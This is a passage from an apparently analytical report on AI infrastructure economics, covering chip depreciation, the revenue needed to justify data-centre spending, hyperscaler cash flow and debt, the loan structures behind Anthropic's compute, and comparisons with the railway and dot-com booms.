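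If chips last three years instead of seven, break-even revenue is more than 50% higher, but the revenue needed for doubling rises by only about 10%. The dispute over chip lifetimes therefore matters much more for whether AI companies are profitable today than for whether they can pay for rapid growth. It becomes more important once growth slows, because replacing old chips then takes up most of the budget.

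A depreciation rate of 20% is higher than most owners' accounts imply, but it fits the fall in chips' market value. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value in the first year. If chips make up 60% of the cost, the whole data center loses about 19%.

Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year, and Lee and Greenbaum describe how an owner can be left with chips that still have value in its accounts but are no longer worth running. If a company buys a chip for $50,000, spreads the cost evenly over five years and has to scrap the chip after three, it still has $20,000 to write off. But A100 and H100 chips still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Older chips can do less demanding work, such as some inference and generating synthetic training data.

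Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that these rents may be high only because compute is scarce. Scarcity probably explains much of it, since H100 rents rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, which is unusual for aging computers. Rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what the same chips will earn after it ends.

In a glut, old chips would probably keep running while their owners lost money. Once the owner of Epoch AI's model data center has paid for the hardware, it is better off accepting any rent above the operating cost of $0.9 billion a year than switching the chips off, even though the full cost is $8.5 billion. Rents could therefore fall by far more than half before much capacity went idle. That would badly hurt the owners and their lenders but help AI developers that had not signed long contracts at the old price.

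When the chips in a one-gigawatt data center wear out, replacing them costs about $23 billion, compared with $38 billion for a new site, because the buildings and power lines can be reused. If chips last five years, a new data center must support about $15 billion in annual revenue to break even. Someone who bought the empty building and its power connection for almost nothing after a bankruptcy would need only about $11 billion a year.

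This advantage is limited, because an industry that doubles its capacity every year still needs new buildings for the additional chips. Lee and Greenbaum assume that existing sites supply 15% of the space required in 2026 and 30% in 2031. They warn that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. Next-generation buildings cost $15–20 million per megawatt, up from about $10 million for traditional cloud data centers. If every second generation of chips needs a new building, owners should depreciate the building almost as quickly as the chips.

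### Published estimates of required revenue

In the best-known estimate, the consulting firm Bain (2025) calculated that meeting demand for AI compute by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital investment a year. Bain assumed that cloud companies can sustainably invest about 25% of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to support that spending. It estimated that companies could provide $1.2 trillion of this by moving all their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, which would leave a shortfall of $800 billion.

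Bain's capex figure is out of date, since AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion annualized in 2026. At Bain's ratio, that much capex would require almost $4 trillion in revenue. But the ratio is probably too strict for AI companies. Cloud companies spend a lot on things other than hardware and keep some profit, whereas Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. If 60% of revenue can go to hardware, $500 billion of capex needs only about $830 billion in revenue, which is less than the $1.2 trillion Bain counted, so the shortfall disappears. Bain also drew that $1.2 trillion entirely from existing budgets and cost savings, leaving out what customers might pay for entirely new products.

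Lee and Greenbaum's 2026 model starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and adds the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need. AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion. Lee and Greenbaum present this as a scenario and do not estimate the revenue needed to justify it. With 20% annual depreciation, the data centers would be worth roughly $5 trillion at the end of 2031 and would need about $2.5 trillion a year in revenue to break even. Paying for that year's capex out of revenue would take only slightly more, about $2.7 trillion, because the value of the hardware would by then be growing by less than 20% a year.

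This model's spending figures may also already be too low. JPMorgan expects $1.4 trillion of AI capex in 2027, a level that Lee and Greenbaum's figures probably reach only around 2030. But if spending then levels off, as JPMorgan also expects, the totals for 2031 may be similar.

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would reach $2.5 trillion around the middle of 2030 if it started at the third quarter's pace and growth fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed. It would take until late 2032 if it started at October's pace. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the industry could reach that total sooner. Lee and Greenbaum's scenario therefore looks affordable on fairly pessimistic assumptions about growth, though investors would have to cover large gaps in the first few years. But capex only doubles in five years in that scenario, and it would have to more than double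 every year to keep compute on its recent trend.

McKinsey estimated in 2025 that AI data centers would need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. It didn't estimate the revenue required either, but spreading the spending evenly over five years and applying the same assumptions gives break-even revenue of about $1.7 trillion in 2030, ranging from roughly $1.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The lowest scenario now looks unlikely because it averages less than $750 billion of investment a year. The middle scenario is a little below Lee and Greenbaum's path, which reaches about $6 trillion by 2030.

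PitchBook made a more skeptical estimate for Anthropic alone. The company would need $345–450 billion in revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May 2026. With a margin below 35%, it would be worth 70 to 81% less. PitchBook's margin assumptions are outdated. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66% of revenue after serving costs, marketing and partner fees, about one and a half times what PitchBook assumed. If that lasts until 2030, Anthropic would need only about $240–310 billion in revenue to justify the same valuation. Shareholders who paid a higher price are counting on proportionately more revenue.

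Anthropic needs less revenue than that to meet its commitments. By November, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which used a slightly earlier total. Most of that is due after September 2027, at an average of about $116 billion a year. If 60% of revenue is available for compute, Anthropic needs about $190 billion of revenue a year to cover these payments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

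The first test comes in the year to September 2027, when Anthropic owes $70.7 billion. At the same margin, paying that would take about $118 billion in revenue. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, so it could pay for this capacity even if it grew much more slowly than it has so far. Any further short-term compute would be an additional cost.

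## Who pays before the revenue arrives

Anthropic can pay for its computing capacity over many years, but somebody has to pay the chip makers and builders up front. Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay them with cash from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. They now spend more on equipment than their businesses bring in, and they rely on savings, shareholders and lenders for the rest. Outside investors can probably cover the spending companies plan for 2027, but they could not keep up for long if spending then doubled every year.

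### The hyperscalers' own cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in after running costs. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow, and when this is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) combines the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for the first nine months of 2026. Their operating cash flow rose 29% from a year earlier to $542.9 billion, but their capex doubled to $556.9 billion. Capex exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in the data, which go back to 2011.

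The five companies also spent $50.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks, so they had to find about $65 billion elsewhere. They would have needed much more if they had not cut buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and they now have few buybacks left to cut.

| Company | Period | Capex | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | third quarter of 2026 | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
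| Alphabet | third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2026 | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | $18.6 billion |
| Oracle | year to May 2026 | $55.7 billion | −$24 billion |
| All five | January to September 2026 | $556.9 billion | −$14.0 billion |

*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives the quarterly free cash flow figures, and *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) gives Oracle's accounts. The capex figures include some non-AI spending, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, because the companies don't consistently report AI investment separately.

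One quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of TPUs, the AI chips it designs and now also sells. Over twelve months, its free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion over the same period, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. Microsoft had a surplus partly because some of the capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late. It cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion for this reason (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Even so, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans.

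Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Its plan for the year implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed at the third quarter's $42.3 billion, capex would exceed it by $21–31 billion. Alphabet's reserves could cover a shortfall of that size each quarter for two to three years. But its capex has more than doubled in a year, and it expects another significant increase in 2027.

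The credit rating agency Moody's made a similar comparison for the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. Key4biz reports that Moody's expects the six to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In the twelve months to June 2026, they generated $644 billion of cash after dividends, about $156 billion less than the spending expected for 2026. The actual gap for 2026 is probably smaller because cash flow has kept growing since June.

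The gap in 2027 depends on that growth. If the $644 billion grew by 29%, it would reach about $830 billion, and spending of $1 trillion would leave a gap of $170 billion. If it grew by only 10%, the gap would be about $290 billion. Wall Street's forecasts are closer to 29%. Murugaboopathy and Dogra calculate from them that the five hyperscalers' yearly operating cash flow will rise by $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, which is roughly 26% a year. Over the same two years, their yearly capex will rise by $534 billion.

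Spending forecasts have been too low all year. In January, Moody's expected the same six companies to invest $500 billion in data centers in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026). After the first quarter, S&P, another rating agency, expected the hyperscalers' capex to reach $1 trillion by 2029 and their free cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. By August, S&P expected capex to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027 and saw no recovery in free cash flow until 2029, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*. The August figure includes SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, so the forecast rose less on a like-for-like basis.

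S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028. The hyperscalers' finances therefore recover in these forecasts partly because their capital spending grows more slowly.

### New shares

Selling shares is the safest way for a company to pay for data centers when revenue is hard to predict, because it never has to repay the money. Alphabet bought back tens of billions of dollars of its own shares in 2025, but in June 2026 it announced it would sell $85 billion of new ones (莊, *AI投資掏空自由現金流？*). It raised $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter.

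AI developers have also turned to the stock market. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, listed its shares in June and plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Anthropic followed in November with a record $81 billion offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was still private in early December.

Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion. If its third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion grows fourfold a year, the next four quarters will cost about $101 billion. The offering would cover about ten months of that without any revenue, and customers will pay most of the bill. The offering also exceeds the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has to pay under existing commitments by September 2027, so it has probably removed any danger that Anthropic runs out of money in the next year.

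At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising $81 billion means selling only about 5% of the company. If the valuation fell by two thirds, raising the same amount would mean selling 16%. Companies can therefore raise a lot of money by selling shares while investors are optimistic, but much less after that optimism fades, when companies are most likely to need the money.

### Bonds and leases

The hyperscalers can also borrow from the public by issuing bonds. Fortune (2026) counted about $121 billion of new bonds from the five companies in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020. S&P counted only $70 billion of debt for 2025, but $115 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The counts clearly use different methods, but both show borrowing rising quickly.

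JPMorgan estimates that companies worldwide raised $368 billion for AI in 2026 by selling investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. It expects them to raise $450 billion in 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. That is $82 billion more, in a year when the bank expects total capital spending on AI to rise by nearly $700 billion. Companies would therefore have to fund most of the extra spending with their own cash, new shares, private loans and riskier bonds.

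The five hyperscalers are not yet heavily indebted. In mid-2026, their adjusted debt, which includes leases, was about $770 billion, or a little over a year of their cash flow after dividends. But it is rising fast. Figures that Moody's Ratings (2026) published in February imply adjusted debt of only about $590 billion.

Moody's also found $2.8 trillion of commitments that its debt figure mostly excludes. About $1 trillion of this is rent for data centers whose leases have not started. Such leases came to $231 billion at the end of 2024 and $662 billion at the end of 2025. In a typical deal, a developer borrows to build a data center, and a hyperscaler promises to rent it for years once it is ready. Accounting rules don't require the hyperscaler to put the lease on its balance sheet until the lease begins, but the promise already helps the developer get a loan.

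Adding the $2.8 trillion to the debt would exaggerate the danger, because some of it is for equipment and power that the companies would have bought anyway, and they can spread the payments over many years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some due after 2031. But tenants still have to pay their landlords if demand weakens, as Bisnow points out, so a hyperscaler that stopped ordering new data centers would go on paying for those it had already promised to rent.

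IFR reports that Moody's and S&P disagree about how to count these deals, and suggests that Moody's stricter view could make hyperscalers hesitate to sign more of them. If more leases counted as debt, some companies could get lower ratings and have to pay higher interest.

### Private credit

Private credit funds collect money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors and lend it directly to companies. Their loans, which already helped finance data centers, now also pay for land, power and chips, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. Many existing private loans come due between 2027 and 2029, when borrowers may have to replace them at higher rates. Of the 607 private-credit borrowers that Moody's tracks, about 17% already use an option to add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash.

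These loans matter most for weaker companies. Moody's rated CoreWeave Ba3, which is well within junk. It rated Oracle Baa2, two steps above junk, and warned that it might lower Oracle's rating. The four strongest hyperscalers account for 85% of the spending Moody's expects in 2027, and CoreWeave for only around 5%, according to The Korea Times. Trouble at CoreWeave alone would therefore hardly slow the industry.

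Oracle is a bigger concern because it builds data centers for OpenAI. It borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion by selling shares in its last financial year, according to IT-Online. If lenders lost confidence in Oracle, OpenAI could have trouble getting compute on schedule, even if Microsoft and Alphabet could still borrow cheaply.

### The loans for Anthropic's chips and data centers

Supplier-backed loans are the newest source of money. The clearest example is Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Its revenue run rate was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

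The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company separate from Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the loans. Keeping the racks, the lease and the debt in a separate company gives lenders a clear claim on particular equipment and payments. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, and Blackstone and several global banks joined them.

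Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, backstops most of the debt, meaning it promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The loan has three parts, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom backstop | Repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
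| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | after A1 and A2 |

The lenders have committed this money but release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Releasing the money in stages protects them somewhat, because the amount they have at risk grows only as fast as the equipment they could seize.

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. Part of that difference pays them for waiting until the others have been repaid, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth. On $30 billion, the difference would come to $825 million a year, or about 2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter, which Anthropic could afford. The backstop probably matters more for persuading cautious lenders, such as insurers, to lend at all.

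If Anthropic's lease payments repay the whole loan in equal installments at an average interest rate of about 6%, they come to roughly $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly Anthropic's entire revenue run rate when it announced the plan, but a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. The lenders were counting on rapid growth, which Anthropic has so far achieved.

The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware.

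| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

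Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from the developers and provides the capacity to Anthropic. At each site, a project company borrows to build the data center and repays its lenders from Fluidstack's rent. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for this commitment at Lake Mariner, where the first lease runs for ten years, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

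Despite Google's promised support, lenders charge 7.75% for Lake Mariner, two percentage points more than for the A2 tranche. Epoch AI thinks this reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the lease does. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings.

### If Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic defaulted on the TPU lease, Broadcom could either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom would then cover whatever they were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

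Suppose Anthropic defaulted just after the last racks arrived, with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of it, Broadcom would pay them another $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. The B lenders get money from a sale only if the racks sell for more than 87% of the original debt. AI chips can easily lose more than 13% of their value in their first year, so the B lenders depend mostly on Anthropic's payments.

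If Fluidstack could find another customer for the data centers, the rent would continue and Google would owe nothing. If Fluidstack defaulted too, Google could either pay the missing rent at Lake Mariner and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that would go toward the debt.

The cost of these promises would depend on why Anthropic stopped paying. If it had lost customers to OpenAI in a year when compute was scarce, another developer would probably take over its chips and buildings within weeks, and Google might want them itself. If demand for AI had collapsed, nobody would pay anything near the old price for the racks. Broadcom and Google would also be losing sales, and might have to honor guarantees for several customers at once.

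Moody's has a similar concern about circular financing. Hyperscalers invest in Anthropic and OpenAI, which spend much of that money on cloud services from the same hyperscalers. These ties could make each company look more secure than it is, since they all depend on growing demand for AI from the same customers.

### How far supplier guarantees can stretch

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That was probably right for 2026, when the memory shortage held back spending. But the shortage also makes the conclusion hard to test, because nobody knows whether investors would have paid for everything the companies wanted to buy.

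Only $4.5 billion of the debt in the case study, about 9%, came without support from Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI sees this part as evidence that institutions will take direct risk on a developer. It does show that they will at 8.5% interest, but it is weak evidence that they would lend ten or twenty times as much on the same terms.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first transaction in a platform that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in that deal, its maximum exposure would be $580 billion, equal to three quarters of the combined adjusted debt of all five hyperscalers. Its exposure would fall as developers made their payments, but with five-year leases, most of the debt would still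 be outstanding at the end of 2028. Lenders would surely ask whether Broadcom could honor such a guarantee.

More guarantors could share the risk. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua, so other chip makers seem willing to help their customers raise money. But they add less safety than unrelated companies would, because chip makers all earn less when AI spending falls. Broadcom is also part of both deals.

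Developers may also need guarantees less as they grow. Lenders put up about $5.50 for every dollar of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, its October run rate of $81 billion would support about $450 billion, so a nearly tenfold increase in lending is not absurd. But Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in the ten months after the end of 2025, and lenders can hardly count on that again. If revenue grows more slowly, borrowing at the same ratio would leave Anthropic with payments that take up a much larger share of its revenue.

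The case study is good evidence that Anthropic could finance its next $50 billion, and moderate evidence for the next $100–200 billion. For $500 billion, lenders would have to rely mainly on revenue that developers were already earning.

### The size of the capital pool

The size of the world's credit markets also limits how fast AI companies can borrow. S&P found that US technology companies accounted for 19% of the debt that nonfinancial companies issued worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other sector. That share included the hyperscalers' $115 billion. If S&P counted both figures in the same way, nonfinancial companies issued at least $600 billion in the quarter, a pace of at least $2.4 trillion a year. The $450 billion of AI debt that JPMorgan expects in 2027 would be less than a fifth of that annual total. Investors could probably buy that much, though many funds limit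 how much they lend to one company or industry.

Faster growth would quickly use up that room. Suppose cash flow after dividends at the six companies in Moody's report keeps growing 29% a year. If their capex rises from $1 trillion in 2027 to $1.25 trillion in 2028, they will need about $180 billion in outside funding, almost the same as in 2027. If it doubles to $2 trillion, they will need about $930 billion, more than the hyperscalers' entire adjusted debt in 2026. If capex doubles again in 2029, the gap will be $2.6 trillion, more than S&P's figures imply all nonfinancial companies borrow in a year. Cash flow would grow faster if the new data centers earned good returns, but not fast enough to close a gap that nearly triples in a year.

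World saving is a much larger pool. People, companies and governments save roughly a quarter of world output, or about $30 trillion a year, including the profits that companies reinvest. JPMorgan's forecast of $1.4 trillion of AI capex in 2027 would take about 5% of that. If capex doubled every year afterward, it would take 9% in 2028, 19% in 2029 and 37% in 2030. Most saving already pays for housing, government deficits and the replacement of worn-out equipment. AI companies would have to offer higher returns than other borrowers, which would raise interest rates for everyone.

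Higher financing costs alone would not make data centers unprofitable. If investors required a return of 15% instead of 10%, the break-even revenue for $1 trillion of data centers would rise from $500 billion to about $580 billion a year. A developer with rapidly growing revenue could absorb that increase. Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies that borrow heavily would suffer first, as Moody's also expects. Sean Hwang of Moody's said in December that limits on the hyperscalers' ability to raise capital may already be emerging. If spending levels off at $1.4 trillion in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, the world has enough savings to fund it for many years, as long as investors still expect to get their money back.

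## How long investors will wait

The world saves enough to pay for many more data centers, so the amount that companies build depends on how far investors will let spending run ahead of AI revenue. By the autumn of 2026, the year's spending on AI infrastructure was roughly five to seven times AI's annualized revenue. That ratio could rise somewhat further, but it cannot stay so high as the industry grows, so spending on compute will eventually have to grow more slowly than revenue.

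### Edelman's rule of thumb

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the institute's head of data and trends, said she expects investors to put up to about ten times AI's current annual revenue into the field each year, so revenue of $100 billion could support investment of $1 trillion. She expects each further tenfold increase in the buildout to take a year longer than the one before. The wording of this rule came from her colleague Jaime Sevilla, and Edelman agreed with it but called the numbers very approximate.

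Edelman argues that investors don't know whether AI deserves billions of dollars or trillions, and would lose enormous sums if they overshot by a factor of a hundred. They therefore assume that recent growth will continue for another year or two, invest on that basis, and look at the results before investing more. This is also her main objection to GATE, Epoch AI's own economic model, in which investors weigh all possible outcomes in advance. The optimal choice in GATE is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

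Wachter and Wachter, in a 2026 economics paper, use the amount that companies invest to infer how much growth they expect from AI. If Edelman is right, this method may underestimate how much growth investors consider possible, because spending follows recent revenue more closely than it follows expectations for the 2030s.

The second half of her rule implies a steady slowdown. If the nth tenfold increase takes n years, growth during that step is

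yearly growth factor = 10^(1/n).

Larger projects take longer: a company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new chip factory takes four to five years. If each tenfold increase in investment takes a year longer than the last, investment would grow tenfold in the first year, 3.2-fold a year for the next two years, 2.2-fold a year for the next three and 1.8-fold a year for the four after that. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI's compute, which was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The time added by each tenfold increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is about a year, but it also mentions eight months and considers four months plausible.

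The tenfold ratio cannot hold at every scale. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion a year, investors would have to provide $10 trillion, about a third of the world's annual savings. Edelman acknowledged that at some point there may not be ten times as much money to invest. Her rule describes a young industry, and at most we can use it to estimate how much investors will provide relative to revenue over the next few years.

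### The rule in 2026

The first half of the rule holds for 2026 only to within an order of magnitude, because the result depends on which companies' revenue one counts and when.

| AI spending | AI revenue | Spending per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $575 billion, hyperscalers' 2026 plans in March | $48 billion, hyperscalers | $12 |
| $730 billion, hyperscalers' expected 2026 capex in July | $76 billion, three cloud businesses | $10 |
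| $900 billion, worldwide in 2026 | $29 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 | $31 |
| $900 billion, worldwide in 2026 | $131 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 | $7 |
| $900 billion, worldwide in 2026 | nearly $200 billion, all generative AI in mid-2026 | $5 |
| $1.4 trillion, forecast for 2027 | $131 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 | $11 |

The first row comes from *The 12x Bet on AI* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post. The capex estimate in the second row comes from Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* puts cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon at $126 billion for the second quarter and links to a report that 85% of hyperscalers' cloud revenue is unrelated to AI. The remaining 15%, annualized, is about $76 billion. The worldwide total is a JPMorgan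 estimate in The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). Hyperscaler capex also includes warehouses and ordinary servers, so the first two ratios are somewhat too high.

The timing makes the biggest difference. Companies committed much of their 2026 spending in 2025 and early 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $29 billion a year. Even if the rest of the industry earned the same amount, investors were backing spending of about fifteen times the industry's revenue at the time, well beyond Edelman's limit of ten. Revenue then grew as they had expected. This suggests ten is not a hard limit, at least while revenue is growing severalfold each year.

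Tunguz thinks the hyperscalers are betting that revenue will grow fivefold within five years. If investors build $1 trillion of data centers when the industry's revenue is $100 billion, that revenue must also grow fivefold, to about $500 billion, for them to break even. They can't wait long for that growth, because many of the chips will be worn out or obsolete after about five years.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

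AI developers make the same bet with their own companies at stake. They must decide in 2026 how much compute to pay for in 2027 and 2028. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel why he would not order as much as his company's growth seemed to justify. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) highlights his warning that a forecast off by one year can bankrupt a company.

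Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion annualized. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years. But he said nothing could then save the company if revenue reached only $800 billion, or if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

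He used a simplified example of a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. The table shows what happens to this developer if its revenue is one year behind schedule, ignoring staff and other costs.

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue if a year late | Loss that year |
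| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | $75 billion | $25 billion |
| 5-fold | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| 10-fold | $15 billion | $85 billion |

A delay costs the fastest-growing companies the most, because they have to order the most in advance relative to what they already earn. Slower growth would make ordering safer, but it would also make investors less eager to fund it.

A developer that orders too little compute makes a larger profit at first, but customers use up the compute it needed for research, and its next model may fall behind. Something like this happened to Anthropic in 2026. Its revenue grew almost as fast as in the tenfold scenario that Amodei had declined to bet on in full, and it had to fill the gap with expensive short-term compute. It could still raise a record sum from shareholders, but it would have had much more trouble surviving an equally large mistake in which it ordered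 too much.

Patel didn't think this caution fit Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run that. Patel also argued that a competitor spending $1 trillion a year would have an advantage over one spending $300 billion. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt before such AI arrived, and that the extra compute would bring diminishing returns. He was more confident about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, but could imagine it taking five.

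Patel thought Anthropic was ordering computing power like a company that expected to wait ten years for trillions in revenue. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions before 2030. His caution makes sense on either timeline, because bankruptcy is so much worse than a shortage of computing power. A developer's orders are therefore a poor guide to its timelines. Until they can see the revenue, even executives who expect transformative AI within a few years will order as if it will arrive later.

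### Railways and the dot-com boom

British railways in the 1840s and American internet and telecommunications companies around 2000 are the usual precedents for investors running out of patience. The railway figures are less exact because historians had to reconstruct them.

| | British railways | US internet and telecoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak investment | about 7% of national output in 1847 | 4.46% of GDP in late 2000, for all software and information equipment |
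| Fall in share prices | about two thirds, 1845–1850 | 78% for the Nasdaq Composite, 2000–2002 |
| Recovery | construction never again took as large a share of output | the Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak |
| What stayed usable | about 6,000 miles of track by 1850 | fiber-optic cable and the ducts it runs through |

Investors lost money in both cases even though demand kept growing. The number of railway passengers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, and internet traffic kept growing rapidly after 2000. The companies had spent too much before revenue from that demand could cover the cost. AI revenue could likewise keep growing for years while the people who financed the data centers lose money.

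Railway construction also continued after investors had changed their minds. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending didn't peak until 1847. Parliament had already approved thousands of miles of track, and shareholders still owed installments on shares they had only partly paid for. The hyperscalers' long leases and purchase commitments could have a similar effect. If investors turned against AI in early 2027, spending might not fall much until 2028 or 2029.

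By one measure, the current boom is already larger than the dot-com boom. Investment in software and information processing reached 5.35% of US GDP in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's summary of a report by the brokerage Jefferies. AI alone accounts for nearly 2% of GDP. Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects spending on AI infrastructure to average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the US spent on its railroads, but only about half the share Britain spent on its railways in 1847.

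The comparison between AI data centers and railways or fiber fails mainly because chips age much faster. If $1 trillion of data centers lose 20% of their value a year and investors want a 10% return, a year without income costs the owners $300 billion. The same amount invested in railway track that loses 3% a year would cost them $130 billion. After five idle years, the data centers would be worth about a third of their original value and the track 86%. Railway investors could sometimes still profit if demand came ten years late, but chips would be worthless by then. Only the buildings and power equipment, about 40% of the cost, would still be useful.

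One advantage of chips' short lives is that a glut of chips cannot last as long as a glut of fiber. After 2000, telecom companies had enough unused cable to put off laying more for many years. AI companies would have to start replacing their chips after about five years.

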